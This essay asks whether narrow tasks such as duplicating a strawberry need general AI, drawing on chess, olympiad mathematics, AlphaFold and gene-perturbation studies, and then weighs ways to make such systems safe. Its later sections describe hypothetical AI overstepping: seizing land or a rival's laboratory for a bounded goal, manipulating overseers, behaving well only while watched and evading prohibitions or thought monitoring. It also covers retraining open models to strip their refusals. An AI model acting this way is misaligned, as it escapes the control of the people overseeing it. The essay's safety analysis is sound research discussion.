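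Hunyuan-MT started as a general language model, which Tencent then trained further on translation. It acquired its wide knowledge much as Gemini did, so it isn't a specialist in the way Deep Blue was. Translation therefore bears out both Bar-Hillel's view that the job takes very wide knowledge and Drexler's view that a system can have such knowledge without being an agent that pursues goals in the world.

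### Mathematics

Newell and Simon predicted in 1958 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, but they were decades too early. When the goal came within reach, many researchers expected a specialized system to reach it. In 2019, a group of them launched the IMO Grand Challenge to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The AI had to write its proofs in a formal language so that software could check every step.

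In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof works much like AlphaZero. In training, a language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into tens of millions of formal ones. AlphaProof then searched for proofs, checked each attempt with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and learned from the ones that passed. People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean for it, and it took up to three days on some of them, whereas the students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

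General models won gold a year later. An experimental model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems for 35 points. Both read the problems in English, wrote proofs that people could follow, and kept to the students' time limit. Google had prepared its model with a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems, but neither system was a theorem-prover in the way AlphaProof was.

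In the summer of 2025, specialized systems did about as well on this contest as general ones. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems, with proofs checked by Lean.

General models have improved quickly at harder mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and mathematicians wrote its top level, Tier 4, to be as hard as research. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems, and within months newer general models were solving several times as many. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check, so this progress is little evidence of whether a model can choose a question worth asking.

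Developers can train a general model on mathematics problems that a computer generates without limit and a proof checker scores perfectly. Such problems had seemed to make mathematics ideal for specialist systems. The general model's earlier training also includes textbooks, so it may apply a useful result from a distant branch of the subject, and it doesn't need anyone to translate the question.

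Yudkowsky's disagreement with Ngo was about science that requires experiments, and he had already made an exception for mathematics, so success in mathematics could not settle it.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent half a century trying to predict the shape from the sequence. Few of them called the problem AI-complete, though some people apparently said in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve it. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes were not yet public, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of them about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. It has since predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, according to Melissa Du's essay *The Scientist and the Simulator*.

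AlphaFold 2 is a pure specialist, with a network that DeepMind built around the geometry of proteins. It also had excellent training data. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told the Center for Humane Technology in April 2026 that AlphaFold is as much "a data story" as an AI story. Scientists around the world had spent decades measuring protein structures one at a time and depositing them in a shared database, which held around 170,000 by 2020. Each entry included both the protein's sequence and its structure, so the network could learn to predict the structure from the sequence.

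Du makes a similar point about several famous scientific models. DeepMind's GraphCast produces a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on one chip, and in 2023 it was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecasts, which take hours on a supercomputer. But it learned from the output of fifty years of physics-based weather modelling. AlphaFold relied on what biologists knew about how proteins evolve. In both cases, people had worked out much of the theory, and what to measure, before the specialized model was built.

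People have little reason to make a general language model predict protein structures unaided, since it can run AlphaFold, as it can run Stockfish for chess. The two kinds of system complement each other, because the language model can help choose which protein is worth studying, which AlphaFold can't do.

### Predicting what a cell will do

A cell is much harder to compute than a protein, and Du explains why nobody can simply do it from the laws of physics. Computers can solve the equations of quantum physics for tens of atoms. An approximation can handle hundreds, and a cruder one, which replaces electrons with simple forces between atoms, can handle millions. A human cell contains roughly 10 billion protein molecules. Physicists can ignore the individual molecules in a gas because temperature and pressure are enough to predict how it behaves. Nobody has found a similarly short list of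 quantities for a cell, where a single altered molecule may determine whether the cell becomes cancerous.

Researchers have tried to repeat AlphaFold's success by training models on data. The Biologist's *The new era of predictive biology* is optimistic about this approach. It says older, simpler models could not predict how inhibiting a gene would change a cell's functions, and that deep learning has overcome the limits on how much biological context a model could take in.

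Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested that hope in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (*Nature Methods*, 2025). They used data from an experiment on human leukaemia cells, in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together, then measured how the activity of thousands of other genes changed. They trained seven deep-learning models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then used the models to predict the results for the other pairs. Five of the seven were foundation models, already pretrained on data from very large collections of cells.

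The main baseline simply added the effects of boosting each gene alone. If boosting gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and boosting gene B lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 when researchers boost both. It used no data on pairs, yet all seven models made larger errors. Addition can't predict the interesting cases, in which the effect of boosting two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. But the deep models were no better at finding those cases than a baseline that assumed nothing changes. When the researchers tested changes to single genes that hadn't been altered in the models' training data, simple linear methods again did as well or better.

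Other researchers have disputed how much this shows. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a model called State, trained on about 100 million treated cells, and reported that it beat simple baselines. Later that year, Miller and colleagues argued that common ways of scoring these models are so poorly calibrated that they can hide real skill. They found that, on better scores, deep models beat guesses that carry no information about the particular gene. The sum of two measured effects does carry such information, so their finding is compatible with the *Nature Methods* result. Researchers still disagree about how to score these models, so the field isn't where protein structure prediction was by 2020.

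The number of cells in a dataset can also make its coverage seem greater than it is. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, or about 200 million possible pairs, and each pair's effect may differ between cell types. The leukaemia experiment covered 124 pairs in one cell type. A hundred million more cells with the same genes boosted would allow more precise measurements of those effects but add no new pairs.

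*Black-box data* (2026) argues that laboratories should produce measurements designed for machines to learn from, even if people can't interpret them, because that is the only way to reach the scale that large biological models need. Markov Bio goes further in an essay, claiming that control over biological systems improves predictably with scale and that biologists should stop insisting on explanations people can understand. If that is right, a specialist model trained on data from enough cells might eventually do for cells what AlphaFold did for proteins.

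General language models have had some success with a different approach. Wu and colleagues, in *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (2025), asked whether switching off one gene would change the activity of another, and in which direction. A language model that could look up summaries of the genes and of related experiments matched or outperformed the best specialised methods. Unlike the cell models, it could draw on the large amount that biologists have written about many genes. The questions did not cover the size of the change, which researchers would also need to know to control a cell's growth.

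### Whether curing cancer needs a general AI

Gillen and Barnett used curing cancer as an example of a task with no known procedure. The companies building general AI cite curing cancer as a reason to build it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, argues that a lack of intelligence isn't holding up cures. AI does best where the rules are complete or the data plentiful, and in her view biology has neither. A cancer treatment may also take years to show whether it has worked, whereas chess gives instant feedback. She told the Center for Humane Technology that people infected with COVID-19 show symptoms in 7 to 10 days, so a vaccine trial can be quick, but most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years.

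The existing data would also mislead a very intelligent AI, which would learn its errors along with its facts. Javorsky writes that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and that hospitals designed their electronic records for billing. More than 90% of the treatments that work in mice fail in people. Even a drug that works may not reach patients. An AI discovered the antibiotic halicin and researchers validated it in 2020, but patients still can't get it. Doctors should use new antibiotics sparingly, so companies make little money from them.

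Javorsky's argument from the growth of medical knowledge is weaker. She cites an estimate that this knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, while drug approvals stayed flat. She takes this as evidence that more intelligence doesn't bring more cures, but the amount of published knowledge is a poor measure of intelligence. If papers pile up faster than anyone can read them, a system that could read them all and identify which ones conflict might be very useful.

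She wants money to go to specialised tools built on good data. Programs already read mammograms well because radiologists have labelled huge numbers of them. Other programs predict whether a new compound will be toxic by comparing it with known ones.

In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, agrees with most of Javorsky's essay. But he thinks she underrates how much depends on finding the right algorithm and how far away it is. He thinks beating cancer will require both reforming how people develop and test drugs and building AI that can reason more deeply about chemistry, physics and biology. His position is closer than Javorsky's to the capability claim, although he doesn't say that such an AI would have to be good at anything outside science.

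In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026) is cautiously optimistic that AI can help scientists make large advances against the disease. Her colleague Kelsey Piper expects AI to transform many other fields but doubts it will transform this one, because language models do best at tasks whose results can be verified, and curing cancer involves many tasks whose results can't be. Demsas adds that people mean different things by a cure. The five-year survival rate for breast cancer is nearly 100% when it is localised and about a third once it has spread, so a program that caught most cancers early would go a long way toward one kind of cure, and that program could be specialised for the task.

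Amodei's essay is less naive than some critics suggest. He lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments, missing data and human institutions, and still predicts a tenfold speed-up. The AI he describes would also do almost everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments. Du thinks such an AI would still need specialist models. She calls language models "scientists" and models that learn directly from physical data "simulators". She argues that reasoning is enough in fields with strong theory, but that biology also needs simulators. The language model proposes an experiment, and the simulator predicts the outcome in detail that could not be learned from reading.

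Javorsky argues that superintelligence wouldn't be sufficient to cure cancer. This doesn't directly refute the capability claim, which is that a general system is necessary. Her own plan relies on the general intelligence of scientists, who choose the problems, gather the data and decide what a surprising result means. She says the world already has more of these scientists than laboratory benches. If she is right, curing cancer requires general intelligence but not artificial general intelligence.

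Demsas's list of obstacles strengthens the claim in one respect. If the main obstacles are regulators, hospital billing and unprofitable drugs, an AI asked to cure cancer without human help would have to be good at law, finance and persuasion as well as biology. According to figures she cites, the available hepatitis C drugs cure 95% of the patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment, so an AI would add little there if it understood only the virus and not insurance.

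### The case for building specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AI should specialize. They begin by arguing that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since it isn't hard to write a program that easily beats him. On this view, people feel general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

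Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They may well be right, but the capability claim doesn't depend on it, because people can handle everything a strawberry project is likely to need, from microscopy to budgeting.

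Their argument for specialists is mostly about limited resources. A system that spends its whole capacity on one task should do better at it than one that also covers unrelated tasks. Training on several tasks can help when they share some structure, but it can also cause "negative transfer", where learning one task makes the system worse at another. They also point out that planning is intractable in the worst case, so a system that plans for only one kind of environment can take shortcuts that a general planner can't. They cite AlphaFold as the model case, and expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse than a specialist at each.

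This expectation fits chess and proteins, but it fits the 2025 olympiad less well, because two general models matched the best theorem-prover there. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that many large models do well by specialising internally, sending each input to different specialised parts of themselves. That may be true, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because they could explain any win by a general system this way. It also doesn't affect the claim about capability, since a system with specialised parts can still do many kinds of work, as a person with specialised brain regions can.

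They want an AI that can quickly learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and at other useful tasks. They refuse to call this general, but a system that can learn biology one month and logistics the next is what most people mean by a general system, and it is exactly what step 4 of the argument for the capability claim requires. They doubt that one architecture could do this and favour engineered combinations of specialist systems, a position close to Drexler's.

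### Where specialists win

The histories suggest that specialized systems work better than general ones when a problem has a clear score and either plentiful data or an accurate simulation, but that general systems work better when nobody can list the relevant knowledge in advance.

| Task | Is there a clear score? | Data or simulation | First success | Comparison in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
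| Chess | Yes | Exact simulation | Specialist | Specialist far ahead |
| Translation | Only partly | Vast numbers of translated sentences | Specialist | General models ahead on most human judgements |
| Olympiad mathematics | Yes, for formal proofs | Unlimited practice problems | Specialist at silver level | About level at gold |
| Protein structure | Yes | About 170,000 measured structures | Specialist | Specialist ahead |
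| Effects of altering genes | In dispute | Many cells, few alterations | None clear | Simple baselines hard to beat |

Chess and protein structure fit the rule well. Translation fits too, because working out what "pen" means could require knowledge from any subject. Mathematics doesn't fit, because general models caught up with specialised ones within a year, even though it had the clearest score and ample practice material. A clear score seems to help any system that trains on it, so it favours specialists only until someone gives a general system the same training.

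The gene experiments are also a problem for the rule, because the models had data on millions of cells and still did worse than simple addition. The data probably covered too few different alterations, which could explain the result without contradicting the rule. But if people decide whether the data was plentiful only after seeing which method won, the rule can never be proved wrong. It would be useful only if people specified beforehand how much of the relevant variety the data must cover.

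Driving is another task that doesn't fit the pattern. People have often called it AI-complete, because a driver may meet a mattress on the motorway or a policeman waving traffic the wrong way down a street, and nobody can list every such situation. Yet by late 2025 Waymo's cars, which can only drive, had covered more than 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel. They handle nearly all of the driving themselves, but when they don't know what to do, they can stop and request advice from Waymo's staff, who have the general intelligence the cars lack.

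Parts of the strawberry project look like problems that specialists have already solved. A program could learn to identify cell types in an image from examples that biologists had labelled. Predicting how a fruit will respond to a flash of light on the ninth day is more like the gene problem, because the growers would first have to collect the data. The decision to print ripe cells or young ones can't be scored until years later, when one of the methods works.

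### What a list of solved tasks leaves out

If some narrow tasks do need a general system, they will stay unsolved until somebody builds one, and a history of successes can include only the others. A list of solved tasks drawn up in 2015 would therefore have credited specialized systems with all of them, whether or not some narrow tasks need general capability. Hofstadter guessed wrong about chess, but its place on the list is weak evidence about the tasks that were still unsolved.

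Funding has recently tilted the record toward general systems. Du estimates that companies building general-purpose foundation models raised about $111 billion in 2024 and 2025, while companies using AI to discover drugs raised about $7.6 billion. With nearly fifteen times the funding, general systems will reach some goals first that specialists could also have reached. The capability claim is that only a general system could reach a goal, so reaching it first is not enough to support the claim. Without Harmonic's olympiad proofs, the 2025 results might have looked like evidence that gold medals require a general model.

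People also change their minds about what a task required once they see how a machine did it. The historian Pamela McCorduck noticed that when a program succeeds at something, observers tend to stop counting it as intelligence. After Deep Blue won, critics said that it had merely calculated. The same habit can make the label "AI-complete" impossible to disprove, since its users can always decide afterwards that a solved task was never a real example. Anyone who thinks the strawberry task needs a general system could avoid this by saying now which kinds of machine would prove them wrong.

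Specialist systems also relied on people. DeepMind's researchers, not AlphaFold, chose protein structure as a problem, recognised that the database was good enough, and redesigned the network when the first version fell short. When a specialist system is said to have solved a task, it usually did so with the help of a team of general reasoners. Such successes are therefore stronger evidence that a task doesn't need a general AI than that it doesn't need general reasoning somewhere in the project.

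The Jargon File was largely right about one of its examples, open conversation. No specialized system learned to talk with people about whatever they liked, and the systems that finally could were the most general anyone had built. But open conversation is not a narrow task, since it can turn to any subject. The best evidence that a narrow task needs general capability would be a job at which well-funded specialized systems, directed by capable people, kept failing until a general system succeeded. None of the tasks in the table fits that pattern.

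## What is gained by narrowing the goal, the knowledge, the actions or the time span

If a task needs a general AI, developers can't narrow the system's abilities much without making it unfit for the task. They can still narrow its goal, its knowledge, its actions, or how far ahead it plans. The claim about risk is only that narrowing the goal does little by itself to reduce it. The other restrictions might reduce it more, but would make the system somewhat less useful.

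### Why a small goal can attract unlimited effort

Suppose an AI scores 1 if two matching strawberries end up on a plate and 0 if they don't. The goal is bounded because the AI's score can't exceed 1. The AI always chooses the plan with the highest expected score, which here is the probability of success. Its current plan has a 0.99 chance of working. Fencing the greenhouse would raise that to 0.999, and then taking over the neighbouring land to keep out pests would raise it to 0.9999.

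| Precautions | Chance of success | Expected score if precautions are free | Expected score if each costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fence | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Fence and land | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |

If precautions carry no penalty, the AI takes both and then looks for a third. If each one subtracts 0.001 points from its score, the AI builds the fence, because that adds 0.009 to its chance of success, but it leaves the land alone, because the land precaution would add only 0.0009.

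The result for precautions that carry no penalty assumes that the AI maximises its expected score, that the score depends only on the strawberries, and that further precautions exist which the AI thinks of and believes would help. Penalising effort makes the score depend on something besides the strawberries, but the penalty has to reflect how much a step disturbs the world, not how many steps there are. If each step loses the AI 0.001 and it finds one step that has the same effect as the fence and the land together, it loses 0.001 only once and expects to score 0.9989, which is more than it would expect if it stopped at the fence.

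A small penalty also restrains the AI only when it is already nearly certain of success. If its chance of success is 0.5 and seizing a rival's laboratory would raise that to 0.9, the penalty must exceed 0.4 points to deter the seizure. An AI attempting something as hard as the strawberry task would start far from certain, so this restraint is weakest on the tasks that seem to need a general system.

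One commenter on the strawberry task suggested limiting the AI's resources instead. A well-behaved AI would either copy the strawberry within a fixed limit or answer that it couldn't. This would prevent the seizure if the limit covered everything the AI might use, including other people's property. But someone has to set the limit without knowing how much the job requires. The AI will refuse the job if the limit is too low, and will have enough for the fortress if it is too high.

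### Systems that don't maximise

A satisficing AI, which accepts any plan with at least a 0.99 chance of success, has no reason to take the neighbour's land, but it has no reason to avoid taking it either, since a plan that includes the land can also meet that standard. Arbital adds that a satisficer could meet its standard by rewriting itself as a maximiser, which the standard does not penalise. This shows only that a satisficer might do so. An AI that considered simple plans first would probably find one that used greenhouses before one that changed its own code.

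Arbital recommends "mild optimization". An AI asked to paint one car pink would paint it reasonably well, keep the side effects reasonably small, and stop. An AI that minimised its side effects would be a maximiser again and might go to great lengths to avoid a few stray drops of paint. Arbital lists it as an open problem to define mildness in a way that an AI wouldn't later abandon, or evade by building a second machine that tries harder.

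Jessica Taylor proposed a partial answer in 2016, called a quantilizer. It takes plans that people might plausibly come up with, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. This makes any given plan at most 100 times more likely to be chosen. If one in a million of the original plans would cause a disaster, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it. The same limit applies to success, so if only one in a million of the original plans would produce matching strawberries, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing them. It therefore suits jobs that people already do fairly well, but is almost useless for jobs that nobody knows how to do.

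Present AI systems may not be maximisers. In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who then put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, replied to one of Yudkowsky's podcast appearances. He argues that training a network to score well on some measure almost never gives it the aim of scoring well on that measure. Similarly, water runs downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower. If Pope is right, nobody is building the kind of system the table describes.

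But a system that doesn't maximise may also fail to stop. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks of an AI's motives as something like habits built up by training. He expects the habits that led an AI to breed one puppy to start up again and lead it to breed another, which would give the AI a reason to preserve itself. He found it hard to imagine training a sophisticated mind that would "stop on a dime" after a single task. AI agents now routinely report that a job is done and wait for the next one, which is some evidence against him. However, those agents learned to carry out requests in general, and Turner was talking about an AI that wants only one thing.

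### What a limited task adds to a small goal

Yudkowsky doesn't propose to rely on a small goal alone. MIRI has taken most interest in a design where an AI carries out limited tasks for its users, one at a time, rather than running things indefinitely according to its own long-term plans. Arbital gives several reasons why this might be safer. The AI can ask its users about an unclear instruction before or during the work. The task can end permanently, within a limited space and time and with limited effort. The AI doesn't have to be as powerful as possible. And if people choose one sufficiently valuable task, finding a safe way to do it may be easier than working out everything that people value.

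Most of this safety has to come from features that a small goal doesn't supply. An AI can ask about an unclear instruction only if it notices the ambiguity. In one of Arbital's examples, somebody trains a program on pictures of camouflaged tanks and of empty forests, but all the tank pictures were taken on sunny days. "Tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pixels" therefore distinguish the two sets equally well. The last is by far the simplest, so a program that always adopted the simplest explanation would look for bright pixels and never ask which was meant.

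An abort button also has to do more than switch off the AI. If the AI has released tiny machines to paint cars, the button must stop those machines too. Arbital suggests calling a plan abortable if, at any moment, people can quickly turn it into a plan with little impact on the world.

That definition relies on a measure of impact. Suppose someone asks an AI to fill a cauldron and it builds a self-replicating robot that floods the surrounding towns. The designers could teach the AI that floods are bad, along with everything else that is bad, or they could teach it to avoid large effects of any kind. The hope is that "large" is a much simpler idea than "bad". But an AI could keep its effects small by freezing everything around it, by altering people's brains so they don't notice what it has done, or by cancelling out the benefits its users wanted.

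Arbital also suggests making the AI conservative. After seeing 20 burritos, it would make a 21st that closely resembled them, and would do so by cooking, because that is how people made the others. It would also ask its users before developing any new technology. These rules suit making burritos, but matching strawberries has no earlier plan to follow and mostly requires new technology, so the AI would either break the rules or repeatedly ask for permission. An AI that asked before every step could still be useful, but only to people who understood the questions.

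A commenter on the Arbital article thought that a general system could learn most of these restraints, so designers wouldn't have to work out each one. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. Another person replied that an AI might appear to have learned a restraint perfectly because its tests resembled its training, but the situations that matter most would resemble neither. Both accepted that experiments could settle some of this, but the second worried that the decisive experiment might also be the first dangerous one.

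### Whether a small goal is easier to instil than human values

Limited tasks appeal to MIRI partly because human values are complicated. Nate Soares, who has led the institute, considers it hopeless to write down what goodness is. He recommends giving the first general AIs simple, limited goals that would end the period of greatest danger, and leaving the larger questions to a later process. He discussed the strawberry task in this context in a 2022 essay on why an AI's abilities may outgrow its makers' control.

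Turner objected in the comments that some goals are much harder to instil than others, and that duplicating a strawberry might be an especially hard one. He thought it would be far easier to build an AI that fills the future with dogs, because some people love dogs, which proves that an intelligent mind can end up with that value. Nobody knows how to raise a child who cares mainly about duplicating a strawberry and has hardly any other values. Turner thought the task might be needlessly hard and so a poor guide to research, though he didn't claim it was impossible.

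A defender of the strawberry task replied that it is difficult in the same way, and to about the same degree, as the "pivotal acts" he most wants an AI to perform, which are single tasks big enough to remove the danger posed by everyone else's AI projects. That is a reason to study the strawberry task if pivotal acts are the right plan. The reply doesn't answer Turner's point about children, since a pivotal act might be just as strange for a mind to want.

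People who share Soares's general outlook also disagree about which task is harder. Soares thinks it would be easier to make an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond than one that does the strawberry task, because "diamond" is a simpler idea than "strawberry" or "identical cells" and the AI wouldn't have to show any restraint. Another participant in the discussion thought the strawberries would be easier, because the job is bounded in space and time and its materials can sit next to the workbench. They are probably thinking of different parts of the problem, since the small, bounded job is easier to carry out but also requires the AI to stop.

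In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner sketches a way to train the diamond-making AI. He emphasises that it would make many diamonds without being a diamond maximiser, because it seems to him "extremely hard and anti-natural" for an AI to reflect on its values and settle on maximising a single quantity like that. In his story the AI takes over the world anyway. An AI with mixed motives may be easier to produce than one with a single goal, but it isn't automatically safer.

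Pope objects that how well developers can instil a behaviour depends roughly on how many examples of it they have. They have enormous numbers of examples of people acting on human values and practically none of anyone duplicating a strawberry. He would therefore train an AI on broad aims with plenty of examples, such as following instructions, doing scientific research and not disrupting things, and then direct it to work on duplicating strawberries, with people supervising the research. The AI would care about many things besides strawberries. Similarly, Pope points out that the best AI poets are general language models asked to write a poem.

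Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, also thinks MIRI has the order backwards. She describes its approach as choosing a narrow task and then adding "corrigibility", a willingness to accept correction from people. She doubts that anyone can define corrigibility properly, and would rather have the AI learn its user's preferences directly, which MIRI considers harder. Her method relies on unfinished mathematics.

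In practice, a system given a small goal sometimes learns the wrong one, though the consequences are not always serious. Another comment on the Arbital article describes a robot whose trainers showed it how to put a block into a slot, taught it to recognise success, and then had it reproduce what it recognised. The robot held the block where it looked to its cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was actually far away. The trainers could see the mistake, and a simple change, giving the robot information about the position of its joints, apparently fixed it.

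Much of the disagreement disappears if a narrow goal can be an instruction to a system rather than its only goal. Developers now mostly do what Pope describes, giving narrow instructions to systems they have trained to be generally helpful. A request for strawberries specifies what such a system should make, while any reluctance to flatten a county comes from its broader training. This supports part of the risk claim, because the small request isn't what makes the system safe. It also suggests that, if the broader training worked, a general system could be safe with both small and large requests.

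### Withholding facts about people

An AI that knew nothing about people would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them, so some researchers have hoped to build one that is brilliant at physical engineering but ignorant of human minds. This ignorance would also help with a failure that Arbital describes. Suppose one person holds up fruit while another presses a button whenever the AI sees a real strawberry. The AI might adopt the goal of getting the button pressed and study the person with the button to find out what makes them press it, which it would do badly without any knowledge of psychology.

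Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that nobody can safely impair a general intelligence in one field. He extends Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars to an AI that designs nanotechnology but can't scheme. He thinks this wouldn't work because the world has many levels, each with its own rules. Knowing how individual traders behave doesn't tell you how a market will behave, and the rules of grammar have little to do with those of a story's plot. A mind that can handle any new level must be able to model almost anything, including people. Ruthenis thinks a system either has this ability or lacks it, much as a simple computing device either can or can't run every possible program.

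The comparison with computers is about what a system could eventually do with unlimited time and the right information. Withholding knowledge deprives it of that information. A woman who could learn Portuguese still can't speak it if she has never heard any, and she won't work it out by thinking. Similarly, a system couldn't learn an operator's name, or that people trust a voice they recognise, by reasoning about plant tissue. Ruthenis also accepts that a newly general system might use its general reasoning rarely and badly, so the danger would take time to appear.

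The makers would have trouble keeping such an AI ignorant of people, however. Its instructions come from people, in a human language. If it runs experiments, it will notice that supplies arrive on weekdays, that certain requests get refused, and that work stops after it does particular things. If people can stop the work, understanding them better also improves its chances of finishing, so it has a reason to learn about them. The makers could monitor it for thoughts about its operators. But one participant in a discussion of such plans warned that interrupting a dangerous train of thought and letting the AI carry on only delays the disaster until a later one, say the twentieth, escapes detection.

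Keeping an AI ignorant of people would also have drawbacks. Today's general systems got most of their generality from text that people wrote, and nearly all of that text reveals something about people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Joe Carlsmith notes that training on such text introduces an AI early on to ideas such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. He thinks this makes those ideas more likely to shape its motives. An AI that knew nothing of people would lack both the skill of lying and the concept of it, and its makers would have to express every restriction in terms of atoms and tissue.

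Some doubt that technical work can be separated from thinking about minds, even in principle. When one writer outlined a plan to have a narrow AI develop nanotechnology, a commenter asked how anyone knew that the necessary designs didn't require thinking about minds. The laboratory work on strawberries, at least, doesn't seem to require it.

### Removing a dangerous subject from the training data

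Researchers have had more success withholding knowledge of a smaller subject from an AI. Companies usually train an AI to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt found it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful in creating a pandemic. The model still contained the knowledge it had been trained not to share.

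For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data and trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did poorly on questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When they tried to put the knowledge back, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

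The models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in front of them, as a search engine might. Ruthenis would predict this, since the filter removed facts but left the ability to work with them. The models were also small and couldn't do original science, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a much more capable system with a laboratory could rediscover the missing facts.

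The filter had little effect on scores in tests of other abilities because those tests didn't need the removed knowledge. It is harder to separate what a strawberry-maker needs from what is dangerous. It wouldn't need to know how a disease spreads between people, but it would need to know a good deal about how microbes enter living cells, because biologists often use modified bacteria or viruses to carry new genes into plants. A filter that removed every document on that subject would damage the project. A finer filter would leave in a lot of general microbiology, from which a capable system might work out some of what had been removed. Filtering is safest when the task doesn't need the subject, and it can't remove dangerous knowledge that the task requires.

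### Understanding that serves other goals

Nielsen thinks this last difficulty is unavoidable. "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use," he writes, meaning that it helps people do harm as well as good. The discovery of quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors, much of modern molecular biology and nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the benefits without making the weapons possible.

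The danger Nielsen describes can arise even if the AI is obedient. A system could carry out its narrow task, stop when it should, and leave behind a technique that somebody else uses to kill people. He thinks many people overlook this possibility because they find a rogue machine implausible and so dismiss the risks of AI. He also thinks that making individual systems refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem, because armies, open-source groups and people who value truth will want systems without those limits. Developers can also reuse much of the work on safe models to build less safe ones.

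Some biologists have already found that an innocent goal can lead to dangerous work. They were trying to create mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, mostly out of curiosity. They came to fear that immune systems wouldn't recognise such bacteria, which might then spread unchecked and wipe out many species. A number of them published a warning and gave up the work. They could do this because they recognised the danger before finishing and were free to stop, but the narrowness of their goal hadn't protected anyone.

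Nielsen's argument is strongest for knowledge that applies widely, such as how to print living tissue, and weakest for knowledge of a single strawberry variety. He is also writing about systems far more capable than humans in most fields, and a general system only as capable as a good laboratory team would produce fewer dangerous surprises. He thinks the best reply is that societies can control laboratory equipment, screen DNA orders and rely on the police, as they do with other dangers. He expects these measures to work for a while but to fail if discoveries come faster than institutions can adapt. If he is right, a narrow goal protects people from an AI's results only when pursuing it produces little knowledge of general use.

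### Limiting what the system does

Makers can also keep the goal and forbid certain ways of pursuing it. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, considers how satisfied an AI would be with its best obedient option, how averse it is to the means of going rogue, how much it dislikes the consequences of failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. A small goal might reduce its desire for power. But the coffee argument implies that even an AI with a small goal has some use for power, so Carlsmith relies mainly on the AI's aversion to the means of going rogue.

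He thinks this kind of aversion leaves more room for error than a long-term goal does. If an extremely capable AI pursues slightly wrong goals for the whole future, the result may be worthless to people. An AI that only has to reject lying, escaping and seizing control can do so for quite strange reasons, as long as it rejects them in the situations it actually meets. Image classifiers show that such reliability is possible. They recognise cats differently from how people do, and specially altered pictures can fool them, but they work well enough for everyday use.

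Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI that still wants some distant outcome may find the nearest strategy that its aversions don't cover. For example, an AI that won't hire people without permission might offer a prize for solving the same problem. It might also behave well during testing only because it is being watched, and its makers can't rehearse the first situation in which it has a real chance to take control. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on AIs turning down power when they are smarter than people and have alien motives, and he wants to move away from depending on this as soon as possible.

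If narrow tasks do demand general capability, the problem of uncovered strategies gets worse. A system can do a task without a recipe only if it tries another method when the first one fails, and a prohibition also rules out a method. Unless the system treats a prohibition differently from a practical obstacle such as a broken pump, the persistence that makes it useful will lead it to get around the rule. Taylor notes that people get around the rules of schools and companies all the time, and sometimes replace the people who made the rules. The results are often tolerable because the people who break the rules still have human values, which an AI might not have.

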